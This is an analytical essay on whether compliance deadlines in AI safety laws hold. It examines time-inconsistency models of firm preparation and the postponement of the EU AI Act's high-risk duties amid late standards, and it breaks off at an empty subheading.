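# Compliance deadlines in AI safety regulation and whether they hold

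## How a compliance date works and what makes it credible

A compliance deadline is the day a legal duty starts to bind the people and companies it covers. In AI safety laws, these duties include testing a system before sale, publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents. Legislators usually set the deadline when they pass the law, months or years before the duty takes effect.

The length of notice does not fully explain whether a compliance date holds. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a transparency law for developers of the largest AI models on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. The law took effect on that date, after three months' notice. The European Union gave companies much longer to prepare for its rules on "high-risk" AI. They had two years,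 from August 2024 to 2 August 2026, for AI in listed sensitive uses, and three years for AI in certain regulated products. But less than a month before the first deadline, legislators adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties by 16 months for the sensitive uses and by 12 months for the products.

One hypothesis is that a compliance date is more likely to hold when lawmakers base it on measured risk or technical readiness than when they choose it to send a political signal. Testing this requires first distinguishing the several dates within a single law.

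### The parts of a legal timetable

Suppose a parliament passes a Diagnostic AI Act. Before companies can sell software that reads medical scans, they must test it against a technical standard. The official gazette prints the act on 1 March 2030.

| Part of the timetable | In the invented act | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 21 March 2030 | The act becomes part of the legal order. No company has to test anything yet. |
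| Application date | 1 January 2032 | Companies must test each new product before they sell it. |
| Enforcement date | 1 July 2032 | The inspectorate may open investigations. |
| Grace period | All of 2032 | Companies owe the duty, but the inspectorate may not fine them. |
| Legacy clause | Products on sale before 1 January 2032 | The maker need not test them unless it changes their design. |

People often confuse the date a law enters into force with the dates its duties start to apply and can be enforced. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* was about 2 August 2025, when some duties under the EU's AI Act began to apply. The Act itself had entered into force a year earlier, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not impose penalties for breaking those duties until August 2026. A company that assumes duties can be enforced as soon as they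 are "in force" will prepare for the wrong date.

A legacy clause can exempt units sold after the compliance date as well as those sold before it. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the application date may keep selling the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. That gives companies some reason to rush a product to market just before the date. The exemption is less useful to makers that have to redesign their products often, as software makers may have to.

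Parliament could also have used a readiness trigger, under which the testing duty would begin, say, twelve months after the inspectorate certified that the technical standard existed. Since a standard might never be completed, drafters can add a long-stop date, here perhaps 1 January 2034, on which the duty begins even without the certificate.

### Whom the dates bind

Most of the real timetables depend on a few legal categories. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reserves its heaviest product duties for *high-risk AI systems*. The term covers AI that is a safety component of certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, or is itself such a product. It also covers AI for listed sensitive uses such as recruitment, education or biometric identification. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can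 competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. In California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Newsom signed, a *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Without the standard, a firm can still comply, but it must work out for itself what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" means, and the authority may interpret it differently.

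For that reason, a timetable usually includes a second set of dates, which bind regulators. In the invented act, parliament might order the standards body to publish its test method by 1 January 2031, so that companies have a year to apply it. If the method comes out in October 2031, they have only three months, because the act doesn't postpone the application date. A company that misses its deadline risks a fine or a sales ban, while a standards body that misses its own mostly risks criticism.

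The EU's amended timetable has several such dates. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how makers should monitor high-risk systems after sale, along with a voluntary template. That leaves firms exactly three months before the earlier of the two new high-risk dates, and even a modest delay would use up most of that time. Legislators have also had to postpone dates that bind governments. Member states must set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies try out AI systems together with an authority. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the AI Act, records that the deadline for these has moved to 2 August 2027.

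### Why a lawmaker abandons a date

A missing standard is one reason to move a date. A more general reason, which applies even when everything is in place and everyone acts in good faith, is what economists call time inconsistency. This means that the policy that is best to announce in advance is no longer the best to carry out when the time comes.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the idea its standard form. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would rather nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building on the flood plain would prevent this, but an announcement that no dams will follow would not, because everybody can see that the government will want to build them once the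 houses are there.

The mathematics is short. Let x₁ be what firms do before the day and x₂ what they do after it, let π₂ be what the lawmaker does on the day, and let S be the benefit to society. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how firms choose x₁ and x₂. A lawmaker who decides on the day itself treats x₁ as settled and picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

But firms chose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expected. A lawmaker who could bind the future would take that into account, and the left-hand side would gain a further term:

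∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The first factor is the effect of expected policy on early preparation, and the bracket is what early preparation is worth to society. If either is zero, deciding on the day does no harm. Neither is likely to be zero for a safety law, since the point of announcing a date years ahead is to encourage early preparation. The harm arises because nothing makes the lawmaker who relaxes the rule count the effect that the expected decision has already had. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since that lawmaker may correctly weigh the entire future from the day of the decision on.

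### A firm's choice

Time inconsistency matters only if firms act on it, and an example with made-up numbers shows when they would. Preparing now costs a firm 10. If it waits and the date holds, rushed work and withdrawn products cost it 25. If it waits and the lawmaker postpones the date but keeps the duties unchanged, preparing later costs it 8. This is less than 10 because money spent later is worth less today and the firm can learn from others' early mistakes.

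A date's credibility is the probability p, as the firm sees it, that the date will hold and the authority will enforce it. Waiting has an expected cost of 25p + 8(1 − p), or 8 + 17p. Preparing costs 10, so it is cheaper when p is above 2/17, or about 12%. Even a firm that is very sceptical about a date can therefore do well to prepare for it.

The threshold for preparing rises a good deal if postponement is also likely to shrink the duties. If waiting would then cost only 2, the expected cost of waiting becomes 2 + 23p, and the firm prepares only when p is above 8/23, or about 35%. With outright repeal, where a firm that waited pays nothing, the threshold is 40%. Talk of "simplifying" a law can therefore discourage preparation more than talk of delaying it.

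Late standards can raise the cost of preparing early. If a firm has to guess what the standard will require and may have to redo part of the work, preparing now might cost 15 instead of 10. Even with no prospect of lighter duties, preparing now is then worthwhile only if the firm thinks the date is at least 41% likely to hold (7/17). A grace period can also raise this threshold. If it lets a firm keep selling while it catches up, so that being caught unprepared costs 12 instead of 25, the threshold rises from the original 12% to 50%. A firm in either position may support the law's aims and still find waiting cheaper.

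If no firm has prepared when the date arrives, keeping the date costs each firm 25 and postponing it costs each firm 8. The lawmaker will keep the date only if the protection lost during a delay is worth more than 17 per firm. If every firm has prepared, each has already spent the 10, and postponing saves almost nothing. Firms that wait therefore make postponement more likely, which gives other firms a better reason to wait.

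Suppose the date has a 5% chance of holding if no firms prepare and a 90% chance if all do, rising evenly with the share that prepare. A firm that expects the others to wait will wait too, and one that expects them to prepare will prepare. Either expectation comes true if enough firms share it, so the same law with the same date could hold or slip depending on what firms believe about one another. The tipping point comes when about 8% of firms have prepared if the duties are safe from cuts, or about 35% if postponement would shrink them.

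Banking has a well-known parallel. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) showed that when all banks fund themselves in the same risky way, the authorities have little choice but to rescue them, and the expected rescue makes the risky funding profitable.

### Who can move the date

Firms do prepare for expensive rules, although on this logic they never should. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, tries to explain why. Its first example fits the logic. Congress passed fuel economy standards for cars in 1975, to apply from 1978. In 1984 and 1985 carmakers asked for relief for the coming model years, and the government granted it only as those years began, when it was too late to redesign the cars. Its counterexample is the pollution controls of the 1970s,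 which the car industry fought and delayed but eventually installed.

Kleit answers that "the government" is several actors. A bureau runs the rule and answers to the legislative committee that wrote it, so it always wants to enforce. The chief executive weighs the cost to the whole country and would relax the standard for an unprepared industry. The firm does not know whether this executive is strong enough to overrule the bureau. If it thinks the probability of a strong executive is low enough, it prepares in full. In Kleit's calculations, the cut-off lies between roughly 15% and 55%, depending on costs and on how much the government cares about the future. A date is therefore more likely to hold when the official in charge of it has little freedom to relax it.

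Two further results bear on AI laws. First, a firm that decides not to comply will miss the standard by a wide margin, because a near miss would give the executive no reason to grant relief. Second, once the executive has granted relief, firms know that it is available and stop preparing early for the next standard. The second result may be too strong for real cases, because a lawmaker can postpone once for a reason that will not recur, such as a delay in publishing a standard, and firms may well believe that it will not postpone again.

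Heavier fines can reduce the credibility a deadline needs. In the example above, a fine of 10 on top of the 25 would cut the required credibility from 12% to about 7%. *Setting the deadline and the penalty policy for a new environmental standard* (Golmohammadi, Kraft and Monemian, 2024) treats the date and the penalty as one design problem and compares charges per period with charges per unit. But Kleit found that when lateness imposes real costs, as opposed to fines, raising those costs can make a rule harder to uphold. When last-minute compliance became six times as expensive, the cut-off fell from 54.5% to 42.6%, because the higher cost discouraged the government from enforcing the rule more than it discouraged the firm from delaying.

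Other remedies rely on procedure or on firms' own interests. Kleit (1992), in *Enforcing Time-Inconsistent Regulation*, the published version of the model, recommends that governments use administrative procedures to commit themselves. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, consider firms that refuse to invest in order to force the regulator to drop a rule. They show that an emissions tax may fail to overcome this, while tradeable pollution permits can, even if no firm trades one. A duty to test a model or report an accident has no obvious tradeable unit.

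Legal Planet's *Do Impossible Regulatory Deadlines Cause Faster Progress?* (2019) argues that the impossible deadlines in US pollution laws had a useful side effect, because industry, rather than its critics, had to ask Congress or the agencies for more time, and the critics could demand further progress in return. The post concedes that this was partly luck and not a controlled experiment, and notes that California has so far met its ambitious but attainable carbon targets on schedule. Still, the argument addresses a question that the models above leave out, which is who has to act for the date to change. A duty with a fixed date begins unless someone persuades the legislature to stop it, whereas a duty with a bare readiness trigger begins only when an official signs a certificate, so those who want delay need only slow the certificate down.

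### Two yardsticks

Comparing real cases takes two separate judgements, one about how the date came about and one about what became of it.

Lawmakers may base a compliance date on risk, readiness or politics. A date is based on risk when they tie it to a measured or estimated level of danger. The clearest example is a capability threshold, which requires safeguards once a model can do some specified thing, though it need not name a day. A date is based on readiness when lawmakers estimate when standards, guidance and authorities will exist, or write a trigger that takes effect only once they do. It still counts as a readiness date if the estimate proves wrong. A political date is one that lawmakers choose mainly to show resolve or to fit a legislative or summit calendar, without estimating risk or readiness.

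Tying a compliance date to risk makes the risk more predictable but the date less so. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this trade-off for a rule that slows down a leading AI developer. The productivity of safety research determines the risk if the rule fixes the dates, and the delay if the rule caps the risk. In Gan's scenario, a regulator wants to cap the chance of catastrophe at roughly 1% a month and add at most 12 months to a development path that would otherwise take 18. The regulator can do both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity. The same trade-off applies to readiness. A fixed date leaves it uncertain whether the standards will be ready, while a trigger based on readiness leaves the date uncertain. Adding a long-stop date to the trigger sets a latest date for compliance,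 but the standards may still be missing when it arrives.

Evidence of why a date was chosen has to come from before the outcome, from sources such as preambles, impact assessments and accounts of the negotiations. Otherwise the reasoning becomes circular, because researchers may call a date political only because it collapsed. Many dates have mixed origins, and these should be classified by the reason that settled the particular day.

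The deadline in the invented Diagnostic AI Act could have five outcomes. It is *kept* if the testing duty binds companies on 1 January 2032 and the inspectorate uses its powers once it has them. It is *kept but unenforced* if the duty binds but nobody investigates or fines, whether because of a long grace period or a lack of staff. It is *moved by law* if parliament amends the act to set a later date, as EU legislators did with the high-risk date. It has *passed unmet* if the day arrives with the text unchanged and those it binds, whether firms or regulators, have not met their duties. It is *replaced* if a new law substitutes different duties before the original ones apply, as happened in Colorado.

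Whether a compliance date held is only weak evidence of whether firms found it credible. A date that firms correctly thought 80% likely to hold will still fail to hold one time in five, and a date that nobody believed in may hold because the legislature ran out of time to change it. Records of how firms prepared, where they exist, are better evidence of what firms believed.

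## The EU's August 2026 date for high-risk AI and why it could not be kept

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the date its high-risk rules would apply to the sensitive uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2027 for AI in the regulated products in Annex I. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples of both. Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps a bank decide on a loan falls under Annex III, while AI that assists in robotic surgery falls under Annex I.

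A company selling CV-sorting software would have had a lot of work to do before the earlier date. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes the main tasks. The company needs a system for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, a quality management system, and technical documentation that an authority can check. It then has to put the software through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that it complies and attach the CE mark.

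There is little evidence of why legislators originally gave the listed uses two years and products three. In the European Union's amending regulation of 2026, they again gave products more time and explained that firms needed time to adapt, but they did not explain the original intervals. The Commission's timetable for technical standards is the closest thing to an estimate of readiness. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, which would have left firms about 15 months to apply them before the August 2026 date. But it set that deadline more than a year before the Act became law, and there is little sign that legislators used it to set the application date. That date fell two years and a day after the Act entered into force, which depended on when the Official Journal published it.

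This makes the August 2026 date hard to classify as either a readiness date or a political one. The Commission had planned for the standards to be ready in time, but the Act did not tie the date to that plan. When the standards were delayed, the date stayed the same until legislators changed the law.

### What firms were waiting for

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. EU product law has worked like this since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

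The process starts with a formal request from the Commission, which the standards bodies may refuse. For AI, the Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards institutes. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. They accepted the request, which covered ten subjects: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

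Experts in JTC 21's working groups write each draft by consensus. The draft then goes out for public consultation, called the enquiry, and the national institutes normally hold a formal vote before publication. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and can warn that a draft strays from the law, but they do not write it or vote on it.

A published standard gains legal effect only after it passes the Commission's check against the Act and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission's checklist includes whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices.

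Firms also have to work out whether their systems are high-risk. According to the National Law Review, an Annex III system can be exempt from that classification if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. A program that converts CVs into a common format might therefore be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants probably would not be. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on such questions, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, six months before the duties were to begin.

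Finally, each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Some of these authorities police the market, and others approve *notified bodies*, the outside organisations that assess certain systems before sale. A country cannot approve any notified bodies until it has named an authority to do so. Many Annex I products need assessment by a notified body. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently need it, and most makers may carry out the assessment themselves.

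### When the support measures arrived

The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) records both missed deadlines for the standards. The table lists these deadlines alongside the other support measures.

| Support measure | Due | Delivered | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards on all ten subjects, first deadline | April 2025 | Incomplete in October 2026 | About 18 months and growing |
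| Standards on all ten subjects, extended deadline | 31 August 2025 | Incomplete in October 2026 | Nearly 14 months and growing |
| EN 18286 on quality management, the first standard to appear | 31 August 2025, as extended | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 | About 11 months to publication, 13 to citation |
| Guidance on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026, final version planned for the end of 2026 | 3½ months to the draft, about 11 to the final version if the plan holds |
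| National authorities | 2 August 2025 | Late in an unknown number of member states | Unknown |

CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the standards in September 2024, only weeks after the Act entered into force. The Commission gave notice of a revised request in January 2025, in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), but adopted it only on 23 June, after the original deadline had passed. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) extended the deadline for all the standards to 31 August, about ten weeks later. The first standard took almost another year, so the new date can hardly have been a serious estimate of when all ten subjects would be ready.

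In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave a more realistic target for the standards, the fourth quarter of 2026, but the duties were due to start on 2 August. Even if all the drafting went to plan, firms had no prospect of following cited standards on that date. The Commission proposed a postponement four weeks after the update.

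EN 18286, the only standard in place so far, deals with how a company organises its work, which is only part of what the Act requires. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of a suite of standards and not specific to any industry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its citation to 14 October. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that uses the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A maker of CV-sorting software can now show that it has adequate procedures for testing accuracy, but no cited standard covers how accurate the software has to be.

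The Commission was slow with the guidance for different reasons. It opened a first consultation on classification in June 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) and held a workshop that December. A week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, said that the guidance had to provide legal certainty and needed more time. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, eleven weeks before the duties were due to apply. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), it then extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not published that version by early December.

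Evidence on the national authorities is much thinner. Legislators cited their late establishment as a reason for postponement, and the National Law Review reports that member states struggled to appoint enforcers, but neither gives a count, so it is unclear whether most member states lacked supervisors or only a few did. Ahern's article suggests why appointments might be difficult, since the Act makes the same national authorities responsible for helping innovators, explaining the law, supervising firms and punishing them.

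The arrangements for notified bodies were also unfinished. An authority that approves a notified body has to specify which types of AI system the body may assess. In July 2026, less than a month before the original date, legislators concluded that this required a list of codes, and they provided for one in the amending regulation.

### Why the standards were late

When the Commission extended its deadline, it described the subject as "technically complex and novel". Under the checklist, a standard has to contain tests that anyone can repeat and that show objectively whether a product meets the law. Such tests are much more familiar for the strength of a cable than for bias in a dataset, or for whether a human supervisor can really correct a system's decisions. The Act also gives fundamental rights the same weight as physical safety, which Ahern thinks considerably complicates the design of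 risk management.

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found how far they were from meeting the Commission's criteria. Even at that late stage, there were fairly basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover.

Borrowing an existing standard did not work either. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations should manage AI. The European Commission judged it unsuitable because its aims and its definition of "risk" differed from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas in the Act it concerns harm to other people, so a company could manage one kind of risk well and the other badly.

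Starting early caused some of the delay. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the Act. The experts spent about a year drafting standards for a law whose wording could change, and the Commission later had to revise the request to match the final text. Waiting for the final text would have avoided that but left only two years for the whole process.

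Consensus drafting also slowed the work, though its contribution to the delay is harder to measure. In October 2025 the standards bodies asked JTC 21 to hand the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if the public consultation went well, in which case the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. They evidently thought that large working groups and repeated rounds of approval were taking up time they could save. With these changes, some objections will go unanswered until after publication, and firms may have to adapt to a revised standard soon after adopting the first.

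Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. It wanted the public to see the committee's agendas, minutes and working documents, and the experts' affiliations. All ongoing projects are confidential under the existing rules, according to the trade unions' newsletter for the committee, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, urged legislators to write product laws in enough detail that standards bodies would not have too much freedom to interpret them.

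In its reply, the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence against the charge of domination, because a headcount does not show who writes the drafts or has time to attend every meeting. The Commission also admitted that it had no official statistics on participation. It argued that the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited.

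The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the decision that closed the case on 25 November 2026, found no maladministration and credited the Commission with a meaningful review of the finished standards. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so.

The complaint could not have caused the original delay, because the group filed it three months after the April 2025 deadline. Arguments inside the working groups may well have slowed the drafts, but the confidentiality rules make this hard for outsiders to check.

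### Could firms have complied without the standards?

Legislators could arguably have kept the August 2026 date. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the duties had been public since July 2024. The company with the CV-sorting software could assess its own product and sell it without an outside body's approval. Much of the work, such as keeping logs, documenting the training data and giving someone the power to override the system, doesn't depend on a standard. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the postponement left the core duties in place, so an early start would not have been wasted.

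The case is weaker for duties, such as accuracy, that require a level of performance without defining it, since authorities in two countries might accept different targets. Even a careful company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 might have assumed it had dealt with quality management, only to learn later that the Commission disagreed.

Firms were also unsure which systems counted as high-risk, though this was more of a problem for products than for the uses in Annex III. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that the draft guidance interpreted one of the tests broadly, so that the test would affect substantially more systems. Legislators concluded that the Act's definition of a "safety component" was too unclear for firms to apply, and narrowed it. A manufacturer could have spent 2025 preparing for duties that it turned out not to have. But most such manufacturers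 had until August 2027 to comply, so the uncertainty does little to explain why the 2026 date had to move.

For makers of biometric systems, the date may have been impossible to meet. Article 43 of the Act lets them assess their own systems if they have applied harmonised standards. Where no such standards or official substitutes exist, they have to use a notified body. The missing standards therefore ruled out self-assessment while the rules for approving notified bodies were incomplete.

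Article 41 allows the Commission to substitute its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was "aware and concerned" about the delay but was not planning to write any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. By then it was probably too late for common specifications to help, since they would also have taken time. But when the standards bodies first reported serious delays, in September 2024, the Commission still had almost two years before the August 2026 deadline.

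The legislators' explanation is mostly about cost. They wrote that late support measures would put the effective application of the duties at risk and raise implementation costs so much that keeping the date was not justified, but they did not write that compliance was impossible. The date could therefore have been kept for most Annex III systems, though firms would have paid more, interpretation would have varied across Europe, and the duties would have gone unenforced in countries without a working authority.

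Nobody knows how many firms would have been ready, because no survey from before August 2026 appears to have measured readiness and published its sample. Legislators referred to consultations in which stakeholders asked for more help, but those who find a rule expensive have the most reason to respond, and a consultation doesn't show what share of firms had prepared to comply.

This gap matters because many firms could have been unprepared in the summer of 2026 either because they were waiting for the standards or because they expected a postponement, which looked likely from November 2025. Records of spending on work that needs no standard, such as documentation, would help to distinguish the two causes. Firms waiting for standards had good reason to do that work anyway, while firms expecting a delay could put it off.

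### What is still missing for December 2027

The Annex III duties now apply from 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties from 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, every requested standard except the one on quality management was still in development.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists the status of the draft standards as of 10 July. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were in public consultation until 30 July, and the one on logging until 20 August. A draft on computer vision had finished its consultation and was awaiting a new vote. The drafts on bias and on data quality were furthest behind, as they were still with the Commission and not due for public consultation until September. The list had no entry for robustness or conformity assessment, although the Commission had requested standards on both.

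The history of EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards will take. In late October 2025 its public consultation was a few weeks away, and the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, so the final stages took 11 or 12 months. If the drafts on bias and data quality take as long from September 2026, the Commission will cite them in August or September 2027. Firms would then have two to four months to apply them, compared with the 15 months the original plan would have allowed. The standards whose consultations ended in summer 2026 should arrive some months sooner.

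Later standards could arrive sooner than this estimate if they skip the formal vote that EN 18286 went through. They could arrive later if quality management was one of the easier subjects, or if the Commission rejects a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements. Either way, the standards bodies are unlikely to meet their target of making everything available by the end of 2026. The Commission's request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

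Some of the remaining guidance will also come late in the period. The monitoring guidance is due in September 2027, and the Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how makers of Annex I products can combine the AI Act with the safety rules they already follow. Those makers would then have a year before their own deadline.

Notified bodies already approved under certain product safety laws may, subject to conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That permission ends in late January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin. If too few of these bodies have obtained approval under the AI Act by then, manufacturers could have nobody to assess their products, even if the standards are finished.

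Legislators did not tie the new dates to any of these deliveries. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. But if the standards on data and bias arrive only in the autumn of 2027, firms will be able to argue for more time much as they did in 2026, though their case should be weaker because most of the other standards will probably exist by then.

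## How the EU moved the high-risk date and rejected a readiness trigger

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the duties for general-purpose models due within weeks. A day later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period.

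That position lasted four and a half months. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that would amend the AI Act to postpone the high-risk duties by up to 16 months for listed uses and up to 12 months for products.

### From refusal to proposal

Companies already had some reason to doubt the refusal in July. The standards had missed their first deadline in April, and the Commission was preparing a bill to which it could add a postponement. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, records that the Commission's work programme for 2025 had promised proposals to simplify digital law in the last quarter of the year.

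About ten weeks after the refusal, the Commission opened a call for evidence on simplification, which drew 513 responses. Several business groups asked for later high-risk dates, while campaign groups and citizens objected. On 23 October the heads of the EU's national governments asked the Commission for "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules.

It is hard to tell how much the industry campaign contributed. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The figures come from a study by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had complained about the standards committee. At one consultation event, the organisers polled participants on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome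 and costly for industry".

These figures are decent evidence that companies had better access. They don't show that access caused the delay, because the missing standards gave the Commission a reason to postpone even if no company had written to it. The Commission also gave the letter's signatories less than they had asked for, proposing a shorter delay and leaving the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

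The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment, the formal study that normally compares the options for a major EU law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options that an assessment could meaningfully compare. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the change of timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission justified the new date on grounds of readiness and cost, but its explanation of the proposal has no estimate of the harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay.

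### How the trigger would have worked

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications (the Commission's own substitute for standards) and guidelines. If the Commission never adopted the decision, or adopted it late, the duties would begin on a fixed latest date.

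| Type of high-risk AI | Delay after the decision | Long-stop date | Start if the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 6 months | 2 December 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 12 months | 2 August 2028 | 1 March 2028 |

The last column uses an invented decision date. With that date, a company selling CV-sorting software would have had to comply three months before the long-stop date, and a maker of surgical robots five months before it.

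A later decision would have made less difference. A decision on or after 2 June 2027 could not have brought forward the date for listed uses, because the six months' notice would have lasted until the long-stop date or beyond. A decision on or after 2 August 2027 could not have affected the date for products either. The earliest the duties for listed uses could have begun was late January 2027, if the amending law had contained the trigger and the Commission had certified readiness on the day the law entered into force, 27 July 2026.

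So the trigger could start the duties earlier than the long-stop dates but never later. This made it narrower than the phrase "linking the rules to the standards" suggests. Companies could still have had to comply before the standards existed, because the long-stop dates would have applied regardless.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that the timetable for the duties would have depended on the Commission's decision, not on the availability of standards alone. The Commission could therefore have delayed the duties after the standards were complete, or started them with some standards missing if it thought that guidelines filled the gap.

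If the last drafts move at the pace of the first standard, they should be cited in the Official Journal in August or September 2027. If the Commission had waited for all of them, it would almost certainly have decided too late to change either date. The trigger would have had an effect only if the Commission had been willing to certify an incomplete set of standards.

### Why the governments wanted fixed dates

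Some lawyers disliked the readiness trigger from the start. Two days after the Commission published the proposal, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex, though the bill was meant to simplify them.

Cyprus held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, in the first half of 2026. By mid-February it had circulated a second compromise text that dropped the readiness trigger and kept only the long-stop dates. The Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains replies from 21 governments. Seven took a clear position on the timetable, either in their general remarks or under Article 113, which sets the AI Act's application dates.

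| Government | What it wanted | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A fixed extension of 12 months for both listed uses and products | A flexible date would prolong uncertainty |
| Ireland | Fixed extensions | Legal certainty for everyone affected |
| Estonia | Fixed dates | The Commission must supply standards and guidance before them |
| Denmark | The fixed dates in the draft | Guidance on which systems are high-risk must come at least six months earlier |
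| Hungary | The fixed dates in the draft | The deadline for regulatory sandboxes should move as well |
| Sweden | The fixed dates in the draft | Strong support, with no further argument |
| Austria | Duties from August 2026 as planned, with penalties later | Protection of citizens and consumers |

No government defended the trigger in its comments on Article 113. Italy's drafting suggestion repeats the trigger's wording, but Italy wanted to postpone the rules on sandboxes too and gave no argument for a flexible date. Germany was the most sympathetic, writing that the Commission's idea went in the right direction in principle because companies need timely standards, but it still asked for a fixed date.

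The other governments' silence is weak evidence of what they thought. The presidency had already removed the trigger, so a government that liked it in November may have seen no point in trying to revive it in February. Still, 21 governments replied, and at least one would probably have objected to its removal if the trigger had had strong support.

The comments also undercut the Commission's reason for skipping an impact assessment. Within about three months of the proposal, governments had suggested several workable alternatives: a uniform 12-month extension, the long-stop dates on their own, and Austria's plan to delay only the penalties. An assessment could have compared these with the trigger.

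#### Certainty for companies

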